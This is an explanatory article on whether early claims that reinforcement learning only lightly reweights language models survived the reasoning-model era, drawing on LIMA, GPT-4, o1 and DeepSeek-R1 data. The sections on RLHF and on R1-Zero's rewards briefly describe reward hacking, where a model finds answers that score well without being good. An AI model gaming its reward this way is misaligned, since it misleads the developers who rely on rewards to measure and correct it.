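# How claims that language model RL was weak fared after the rise of reasoning models

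## What was claimed in 2023 and 2024, and what "only reweights" means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by letting it try things, scoring the results, and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human Go players, learned this way, and from 2022 companies used a form of RL to turn language models into chat assistants. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers thought that RL did little to a language model. They believed that the model's knowledge and skill came from an earlier, much larger stage of training, and that RL only changed how often the model used them. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both models had been trained with large-scale RL, wrote out long reasoning before answering, and did far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. Whether this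 refutes the earlier view depends on the version of it, because people had made several different claims in similar words.

### From base model to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text, producing a base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that a base model has learned to continue its training text but not to follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards.

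Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model still predicts the next token, but on a curated set of instructions with good answers, so it learns to answer by imitation.

The next stage is RL from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the base model GPT-3 was turned into the assistant InstructGPT. People ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. During RL, the language model samples complete answers, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. Because the reward model only imitates human judgement, a language model optimized hard enough against it finds answers that score well without being good,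 which is called reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was when RL began.

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course on post-training gives two examples: a question about the sum of all primes below 20, with reward 1 if the extracted answer is 77, and a request for a Fibonacci function, with reward 1 if the code passes its tests. The algorithms are the same as in RLHF. DeepSeek used one called GRPO, which scores each rollout against the others for the same question. The practical difference was in the length and use of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The order of the training stages is only a convention, and DeepSeek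 made R1-Zero by running RL directly on a base model, with no SFT in between.

Two measures recur in the evidence. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. An experimenter who draws n answers and finds c of them correct estimates it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers misses all the correct ones. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

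On a whole test, pass@k is an average over questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. If the model had a 79.8% chance on every question, 64 tries would have solved practically all of them. Since 10% remained unsolved, its chance of success must vary by question, with some nearly always solved and others nearly never. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many tries. Training that raises pass@1 but leaves coverage unchanged is called sharpening.

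### Who claimed what

Eight claims came up again and again, two of them older than 2023.

- Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed in May 2023 that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, so that post-training leaves ability about where it was.
- RL is a small last step: LeCun (2017), in slides from January of that year, compared it to the cherry on a cake whose bulk is learning by prediction.
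- In December 2023 Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that fine-tuning changes the model's preferred token at only a few positions, mostly in matters of style.
- RL brings out what pretraining put there: OpenAI wrote in January 2022 that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had and has a limited ability to teach new ones.
- In March 2024 Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that models in RL fail to explore much beyond solutions they could produce after SFT, a finding close to the later claim that RL solves no problem the base model could not.
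- RL teaches no new skills: *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published that February, put its gains from RL down to promoting correct answers already among the model's top candidates, and saw no improvement in "fundamental capabilities".
- Strong RL needs a true reward, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose post *RLHF is just barely RL* appeared in August 2024.
- Karpathy added in the same post that the next large step would require objective rewards for open-ended work, such as summarising an article or rewriting a program in another language.

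Some of these claims were about something narrower than RL in general. OpenAI's remark concerned RLHF on GPT-3, and the reason it gave was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That reason does not apply to a larger run with another kind of reward. *LIMA* groups instruction tuning and RL together as "alignment", although its main model was trained without RL. Lin and colleagues use "alignment tuning" for both SFT and RLHF. They compared tokens in three pairs of small models, and the tuned model had been through RLHF in one pair and only SFT in the other two. Readers could easily come away from such papers with a low opinion of RL in general.

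Havrilla and colleagues, by contrast, used a default reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. That is RLVR, so their pessimism does bear on the later reasoning models. Karpathy explicitly distinguished RLHF from RL in general, writing "RL is powerful. RLHF is not." Someone who accepted that distinction in August 2024 had no reason to expect a model like o1 to disappoint, unlike someone who had generalised from RLHF to all RL.

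### Three readings of "lightly reweights"

The sentence "RL only lightly reweights what pretraining taught" runs together three statements that call for different measurements.

"Only reweights" may mean that RL hardly changes the model's ability, which can be tested by comparing pass@1, or any ordinary test score, before and after RL. It may mean that RL hardly changes the model itself, which can be tested by comparing output probabilities before and after, token by token or over whole answers. It may also mean that the model could already have solved, given enough tries, every problem it solves after RL. This third claim is about coverage, and test scores alone cannot confirm or refute it.

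In real data, one reading of "only reweights" can hold while another fails. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL raised the model's accuracy under majority voting, where the most common of K sampled answers counts, but did not raise pass@K, so the model's ability improved without extending its reach. A small change in the model can also go with a large change in ability, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, an average increase of 1.4% in each token's probability, which would be barely noticeable to an analyst looking at single tokens, makes the whole solution about a million times more probable.

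### What the mathematics of reweighting allows

The word "reweights" has an exact sense, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out. Fix one question. Let y be a complete answer, r(y) its reward, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and π(y) its probability under the model in training. RL with a KL penalty tries to maximise

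J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

with both sums over all possible answers. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the reference, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separation.

The best π has a closed form, and the proof is short; *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in this version. Write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two sums:

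J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Call its sum over all answers Z, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting gives

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z.

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is maximized only at π = π*. Ideal training would therefore multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r(y)/β), then rescale the results to sum to 1. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, and two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model.

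In this sense RL does "only reweight", but the changes in probability need not be small. Suppose the correct answer to some question has a probability of one in a million under the base model, and the reward is 1 for this answer and 0 for every other.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the correct answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0000074 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.022 |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 0.62 |
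| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.998 |

At β = 0.5, RL raises the probability of the correct answer from one in a million to about seven in a million, and no user would notice. At β = 0.05, the same formula has the model give that answer almost every time. The difference comes from the KL penalty. Putting almost all the probability on a one-in-a-million answer requires a KL divergence of about 13.8, which means a penalty of 6.9 at β = 0.5 and 0.69 at β = 0.05. The reward is at most 1, so it outweighs the penalty only at the lower β. The correct answer becomes more likely than all the others combined when β falls below about 0.072. Someone could therefore be right that RL reweights the base model and still be quite wrong about what to expect from it.

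Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the safety of AI systems built on pretrained models, adopted this reading and noted that a strong penalty keeps the update modest. Korbak and colleagues also showed that with no penalty, the objective favours a model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers, even if this makes it an unnatural model of language. They took this collapse as a sign that RL was the wrong way to think about fine-tuning. In support, they cited a non-RL method that minimises a divergence and works about as well, whereas RL without the divergence term degenerates.

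That conclusion has held up less well than the derivation. The paper's examples are rewards for inoffensive or well-liked text, where a model that always produced the one best sentence would be useless. This objection doesn't apply to a mathematics question with one right answer, and a footnote in the paper already allows that one may care only about the best output in tasks with a given input. By 2025 developers had acted on this. According to Lambert, RLVR on single-turn mathematics usually sets the penalty weight β to zero, because a checking program is harder to fool than a reward model. Lambert also reports that the penalty has begun to return in long tasks with tools, where it keeps training stable.

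When β is zero, the formula no longer ties the trained model to the base model, but sampling still does, because RL can only reinforce an answer that turns up in a rollout. If the correct answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, only about 16 in a million groups of 16 rollouts will contain it. A group in which every rollout fails provides no learning signal in GRPO, and Lambert lists discarding such groups among the standard recipes. The 0.998 in the table is the value at the optimum, which a real run on that one question would almost certainly never reach.

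However, the derivation treats each question separately, as though training could set the probability of every answer freely. A neural network uses the same weights for all questions, so success on easier ones may raise the probability of the right answer to a harder one from negligible to merely low, after which sampling can find it. The theorem does not rule this out, and experiments are needed to show whether it happens and how far it goes.

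### Impossible within how many tries?

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite string, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Taken literally, the claim that RL "only raised the probability of something the base model could already produce" is therefore always true, so it is never true that "the base model could not have solved this". These claims are worth arguing about only when someone specifies a number of tries.

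If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in a million, this probability is 0.006% for 64 tries, 0.1% for 1,000 and 63% for a million. Whether a base model counts as able to solve a problem therefore depends on how many tries it gets.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a count of problems newly solved after RL means little without k, the number of tries allowed per problem. The experiment used 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, got wrong before RL, when it always chose its most probable token, and got right afterwards. By that test, RL had added 29 solutions. But when the base model was given 64 random tries at each problem, its pass@k was 0.235 at k = 1 and 1.00 at k = 64, so it could already solve all 29. These problems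 are easy for a model of this kind, and the result does not show whether the same is true of hard ones.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, tried to build the budget into the definitions. They restate the KL-penalised objective in the terms of physics, as a free energy: the energy of an answer is its reward with the sign reversed, β acts as a temperature, and the distribution with the lowest free energy is the same π* as before. The restatement also covers SFT, where an answer has low energy if the demonstrations make it more probable than the base model does. For any two answers a and b, the optimum satisfies

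log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β,

so a rare answer overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds its handicap in log-probability. This is why a skill can seem to appear suddenly as training goes on, with no new behaviour behind it.

Li and Liu use Korbak's mathematics and add the notion of accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set, whichever algorithm is used. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "effective support" for much the same idea.

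Li and Liu divide elicitation into behaviour that the base model already shows in ordinary sampling and behaviour in the tail, which appears only over many samples. Tail reweighting is the easiest to mistake for creation because the gains on a test can be very large. Li and Liu call the next category barrier-crossing, where success needs a chain of steps that are each unlikely. If a solution has ten steps and the model has a one-in-four chance of getting each right, whole attempts succeed about once in a million. A procedure that could recognise a good step and continue from it would need four tries per step on average, or 40 in all. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, and tools can all work this way, and they hold that RL creates capabilities when combined with such mechanisms. Their last category is behaviour to which the base model gives zero probability, a limiting case that a softmax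 model never quite reaches.

The paper that proposed the scheme concedes that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no agreed way to measure it. Two laboratories with different budgets could classify the same gain differently and both be right, though the scheme does at least require them to state their budgets. The new vocabulary has not settled the underlying dispute either, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) was still testing rival explanations of what RL adds to a base model.

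### What the verdicts require

Each claim should be judged as it was worded, and only on the kinds of training it covers. The results from o1 onwards therefore bear on a claim about all RL on language models, but the strength of RLVR doesn't refute a claim about RLHF alone.

A claim *held* if later measurements agree with its predictions across that whole range. It *held in part* if they agree with it under one reading, kind of training or range of difficulty but contradict it under another that its wording also covers. It *failed* if they contradict its main prediction by more than chance or a flaw in one experiment could explain. It is *unsettled* if competent studies disagree, if the answer changes with the number of tries, or if nobody has yet made the measurement that would decide it.

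## The claim that post-training leaves ability unchanged

In the spring of 2023, two groups concluded from different evidence that post-training does little for a language model's ability. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same exams before and after RLHF and found almost no change in the average score. Zhou and colleagues proposed that post-training of any kind mainly teaches a model how to present what it learned in pretraining. Their claim implies that no kind of post-training, including large-scale RL on mathematics, should change exam scores much, whereas OpenAI's finding applies only to preference training.

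### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the SAT, the American law-school admission test and three sommelier exams. Each prompt began with worked examples, because a base model needs a pattern to continue. The model then wrote a short explanation and picked a letter. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI wrote more bluntly on GPT-4's launch page that RLHF "does not improve exam performance" and lowers it unless developers work to prevent that.

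Behind the level average, 13 scores rose and 15 fell, and the average exam moved by 5.5 points in one direction or the other.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
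| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| MKSAP (medicine) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

Most of these changes are too small to attribute to RLHF. The ten-point gain on GRE Quantitative amounts to four questions. If the two models disagreed on ten of the 40 questions, and a coin toss decided which was right each time, one model would finish at least four questions ahead about a third of the time. The fall on the medical exam is harder to explain by chance because the exam is so long. Even if the models disagreed on a quarter of its questions, coin tosses would produce a gap of 34 or more questions only about one time in 25. So RLHF may have slightly reduced GPT-4's medical knowledge, or its ability to show that knowledge, and there is no sign of a general gain.

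OpenAI did find effects of post-training elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite a popular misconception, the base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and the RLHF model did much better. On a sample of exam questions, the base model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, and post-training made its calibration clearly worse. OpenAI's finding therefore covers only scores on multiple-choice exam questions. It left written answers out of the comparison because the RLHF model's skill at following instructions would have given it an unfair advantage.

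The exams also gave little information about competition mathematics, where GPT-4 was very weak both before and after RLHF. The AMC 12 offers five options per question, so the base model's 20% is what random guessing would earn. On the easier AMC 10, the two models scored 28% and 24%. The exam average was dominated by subjects such as history, biology and wine, so it could not show how a different kind of training might affect competition mathematics.

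### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues called the broader claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. They derived the testable prediction that if post-training mostly teaches a style, a small number of examples should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used SFT on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, to turn Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA into a model called LIMA. Four hundred of the examples were questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from Reddit, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 in the voice of a helpful assistant.

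Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection.

That last comparison is the cleanest, because both models had the same pretraining. It shows that a thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model more than 52,000 ordinary ones. The win over DaVinci003 is much weaker evidence about RLHF, because the two models came from different base models and either pretraining or post-training could account for the result. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that studies like LIMA show superficial methods can achieve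 part of what post-training does, which leaves open how much of post-training is superficial.

In addition, the crowd workers judged answers to prompts that typically asked for parenting advice or a recipe. The prompts came from Reddit and the research team. Workers could prefer one answer to another without finding out whether either model could solve a hard problem.

A model's win rate in preference comparisons cannot stand in for a test of its ability, as Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers using the comparison prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA copy's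 answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%, apparently because the LIMA copy sounded more like a chatbot. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%.

The same team varied the number of training examples from 0 to 10,000 for models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Accuracy P grew roughly as a power law in the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/b), with b fitted to each case. LIMA's hypothesis implies that improvement should level off early, but the team found this only for style. When they sorted wrong answers by type of mistake, formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. They concluded that the hypothesis was at best an over-simplification.

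This objection was fair but limited. All the training was SFT, so the results were not evidence about RL. The mathematics training and test questions also came from the same collection, so some of the gain may reflect practice with one kind of problem. A defender of LIMA could still reply that nobody had shown that post-training produced a large gain on hard questions.

### o1

The post that announced o1, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports results on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guessing is nearly useless. With one try per problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, an early version called o1-preview 44.6%, and o1 74.4%. (The main text of the post puts GPT-4o at 12%.)

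These figures do not isolate the effect of RL, because GPT-4o had already been through post-training and OpenAI did not disclose o1's base model or what else went into o1. A plot in the same post is better evidence. It shows o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME rising smoothly with the logarithm of RL compute. Every point comes from the same model during training, so a better base model cannot explain the rise.

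o1 learned to make use of long answers as well as to write them. It does write more before it answers, and a second plot shows its accuracy rising with the time it spends on a problem. But extra computation did little for GPT-4o. When OpenAI sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest test of the claim, because it went from base model to reasoning model by RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training procedure, whereas OpenAI did not publish its own.

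The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek placed each question inside a fixed template describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons and then answers. The reasoning and the answer each had to go inside their own pair of tags. DeepSeek deliberately left out any advice on how to reason and any sample solution, so that any method that appeared would come from the training.

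A program then computed an accuracy reward and a format reward and added them with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. For mathematics, the program compared the model's answer, which had to be in a specified place such as a box, with the known answer. For programming, it compiled the code and ran it against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because of the risk of reward hacking.

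For each question q, the model sampled a group of G = 16 rollouts, o_1 to o_16, with rewards r_1 to r_16. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of its group:

A_i = [r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)] / std(r_1, …, r_G).

If four of the 16 rollouts are correct and the format reward is the same for all, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others −0.26. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push than a common one. The algorithm changes the model's weights to increase

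J = average over questions of (1/G) Σ { min[ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i] − β D_KL },

where the sum runs over the group and ρ_i = π(o_i|q) / π_old(o_i|q). This ratio measures how much more probable rollout i has become under the model being updated, π, than under the model that sampled it, π_old. Multiplying it by the advantage rewards the algorithm for making good rollouts more probable and bad ones less so. The clip function holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. Together with the minimum, it removes any benefit from pushing a rollout further once its probability has moved that far in the desired direction, which keeps a single batch from wrenching the model out of shape. The last term, D_KL, is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model.

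Very little in R1-Zero's training objective limited how far it could move from the base model. DeepSeek set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.001. Ideal KL-penalised training would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by exp(1/β), which at this β is a number with 435 digits. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer tied the model to the base model.

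Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek initially limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy and response length both jumped when it doubled the limit at step 8,200.

On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from an average of about 2.3 correct answers out of 15 to about 11.7. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The first version, from January 2025, reported 71.0%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%.

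RL seems to have done more than teach the model to fill in the template properly, though some of the base model's early failures may well have been formatting errors. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that formatting is quick to learn, but R1-Zero was still improving after 8,000 steps. Its improvement also varied with difficulty. On MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. If RL had only fixed formatting, it would have helped at every level and the gains would have ended early.

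The 2024 AIME took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so test questions may have leaked into that data. DeepSeek deleted training text that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with a test question, but it concedes that paraphrased questions could remain. However, the base model had seen the same text and scored only 15.6%. On the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after the pretraining data ended, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, scored 43.2%.

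### Why exam scores can stand still while reasoning improves

DeepSeek-V3 is also useful because it differs from R1-Zero only in its post-training. DeepSeek made both from the same base model, using SFT followed by RL for V3. R1, the version meant for users, also starts from that base model and goes through several rounds of SFT and RL.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
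| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Replacing the whole of post-training barely changed the MMLU scores, but the AIME scores differ by a factor of two, so a researcher who had only the MMLU scores would miss the change. OpenAI's figures follow a similar pattern. Between GPT-4o and o1, MMLU rose from 88.0% to 90.8%, while within GPQA Diamond the physics score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% and the biology score from 61.6% to 69.2%.

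Much of the difference lies in how many steps an answer takes. If training raises a model's accuracy on each step of an argument from 95% to 99%, its score on one-step questions rises by the same amount, which would be hard to detect on a short exam. On problems that take 20 steps, all of which must be right, its score rises from 36% to 82%. Real models can also go back and fix mistakes, which widens the gap further. Recall questions are different, because a model that never learned the date of a treaty cannot work it out by thinking for longer. The exams in OpenAI's comparison relied heavily on recall and short arguments. The sample prompt in *GPT-4 Technical Report* caps the explanation before each answer at 512 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's rollouts could be more than a hundred times as long.

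The rewards differed as well. RLHF raters, who choose between two chatbot replies, seldom check a derivation line by line. A reward model trained on their choices favours answers that are clear, polite and plausible, and does little to reinforce spending thousands of tokens making sure that a number is right. R1-Zero's reward depended on whether the number was right, so GRPO reinforced whatever made correct results more frequent. The average rollout grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as the model began checking its work and trying other approaches, as in the much-quoted "aha moment".

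On this account, preference training should leave exam scores unchanged even in a model that has already learned to reason. DeepSeek's figures for R1 allow a check. R1's last training stage was an RL run of 1,700 steps, with rewards from preference models added for the final 400. During that stage, its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its score on MMLU, a knowledge exam, went from 91.0 to 90.8, and its AIME score went from 78.1 to 79.8. The check is rough because the stage also included questions with checkable answers, which probably explain a large rise in programming-contest rating, from 1746 to 2029. Still, users would have noticed a big change, while the MMLU score barely changed, as with GPT-4.

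The same division between SFT and RL appears in small models. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a minimal round of SFT, conveying only the form of an answer, was enough to prepare OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, for RL. RL then improved its reasoning. So LIMA's account of form looks right, at least for this model, and the mistake was to extend it to everything else post-training might do.

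### A version of the hypothesis that survives

Some researchers have tried to rescue the hypothesis by making it precise. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so that critics and defenders were often testing different things. Their replacement measures information. Let T be a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

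C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity for programs that may use a pretrained model with weights θ. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. That is, the weights already contain almost everything a good solution needs, and a short program can supply the rest.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote theirs in Python and counted the script plus the compressed training examples, small add-on to the weights, or prompt that it included. They tested three open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. They also compared checkpoints from different stages of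 training. A base model could reach good scores, but reaching its best scores could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. Needing thousands of examples to improve at mathematics is compatible with the new hypothesis, because thousands of examples are still a short program compared with a large model's weights. But the hypothesis no longer implies that post-training leaves ability unchanged. Post-training can turn a model that needs a gigabyte of added program into one that needs almost none, and a user who just types in a question will see that as a large gain in ability.

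The definition is also very generous, because it counts a program's length and ignores its running time. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions for RL average 122 tokens each, or roughly 13 megabytes of text in total. A script that contained those questions and their answers, ran GRPO on the base model and then attempted the AIME would count as a program of about that size. Adding the questions on other subjects might bring it to tens of megabytes, which is tiny next to a model with 671 billion parameters. Even R1-Zero could therefore count as a superficial adaptation under this definition. The redefined hypothesis may well be true, but it would have given no one in 2023 a reason to expect RL to be weak.

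### Verdicts

The claim that preference training leaves ability unchanged held for average scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. RLHF changed GPT-4's average across 28 exams by 0.3 points, and the stage of R1's training that introduced preference rewards changed its MMLU score by 0.2. This result does not extend to calibration or to resisting popular misconceptions, both of which changed when OpenAI post-trained GPT-4.

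The claim failed as a statement about post-training in general. Zhou and colleagues counted RL as part of alignment, and their claim covered both knowledge and capabilities. The part about knowledge has held up fairly well, judging by MMLU. The part about capabilities predicted that no form of post-training would greatly change what a model can do, but RL raised DeepSeek-V3-Base from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME with no change to its pretraining. Whether RL also raised coverage is a separate question.

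## The claim that RL is a small last step in training

RL made DeepSeek-V3-Base far better at mathematics, but it could still have been a minor part of the model's training. The best-known version of this idea comes from Yann LeCun, who compared intelligence to a cake in 2016, when he directed AI research at Facebook. In his comparison, learning by prediction is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and RL is the cherry. Researchers later applied the comparison to language models, with pretraining as the cake, SFT as the icing and RLHF as the cherry.

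The comparison can mean that developers spend little compute on RL. It can also mean that a model learns little from each attempt, which was LeCun's own argument. His slides put RL at a few bits for some samples, labelled examples at 10 to 10,000 bits each, and prediction at millions of bits per sample. RL could still take a lot of compute if LeCun is right about information, because a model that learns little from each attempt may need a great many attempts, and each one uses compute.

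### What DeepSeek spent on R1

DeepSeek has published enough data to calculate RL's share of training compute for its early models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the H800 GPU hours used for each stage of training V3, and a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* lists them for R1-Zero and R1.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Relative to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3 | 2,664,000 | 100% |
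| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.5% |
| V3's own post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating SFT data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 together | 147,000 | 5.5% |

R1-Zero's RL run took 101,000 GPU hours, or 3.8% of the 2,664,000 used to pretrain V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% because it rounds the run to 100,000 hours. The run used about 20 times as many GPU hours as all of V3's post-training, but fewer than were used to train the base model to handle longer texts.

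At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the last row comes to $294,000. That excludes pretraining the base model, which would cost $5.3 million at the same price, and DeepSeek's trial runs with a smaller model on older chips.

GPU-hours probably overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because chips spend much of an RL run generating rollouts, which uses less of their capacity than pretraining does. The research group Epoch AI assumes in *R and D vs training compute* that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a GPU-hour of RL does half as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining, and R1-Zero's share falls to about 1.9%.

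The cherry analogy fairly described RL's small share of R1-Zero's training compute, but it was misleading about RL's effect, which was a large improvement in the model's mathematics.

### RL's share since R1

Developers then scaled RL up quickly, though few published its share of total training compute. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, from April 2025, reports that the company increased RL training compute by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI, in *How far can reasoning models scale*, found the same tenfold increase from o1 to o3 in OpenAI's launch chart, and judged that the chart most likely counted only reasoning training. RL's share of o3's total training compute can't be calculated from this increase without the size of o1's run.

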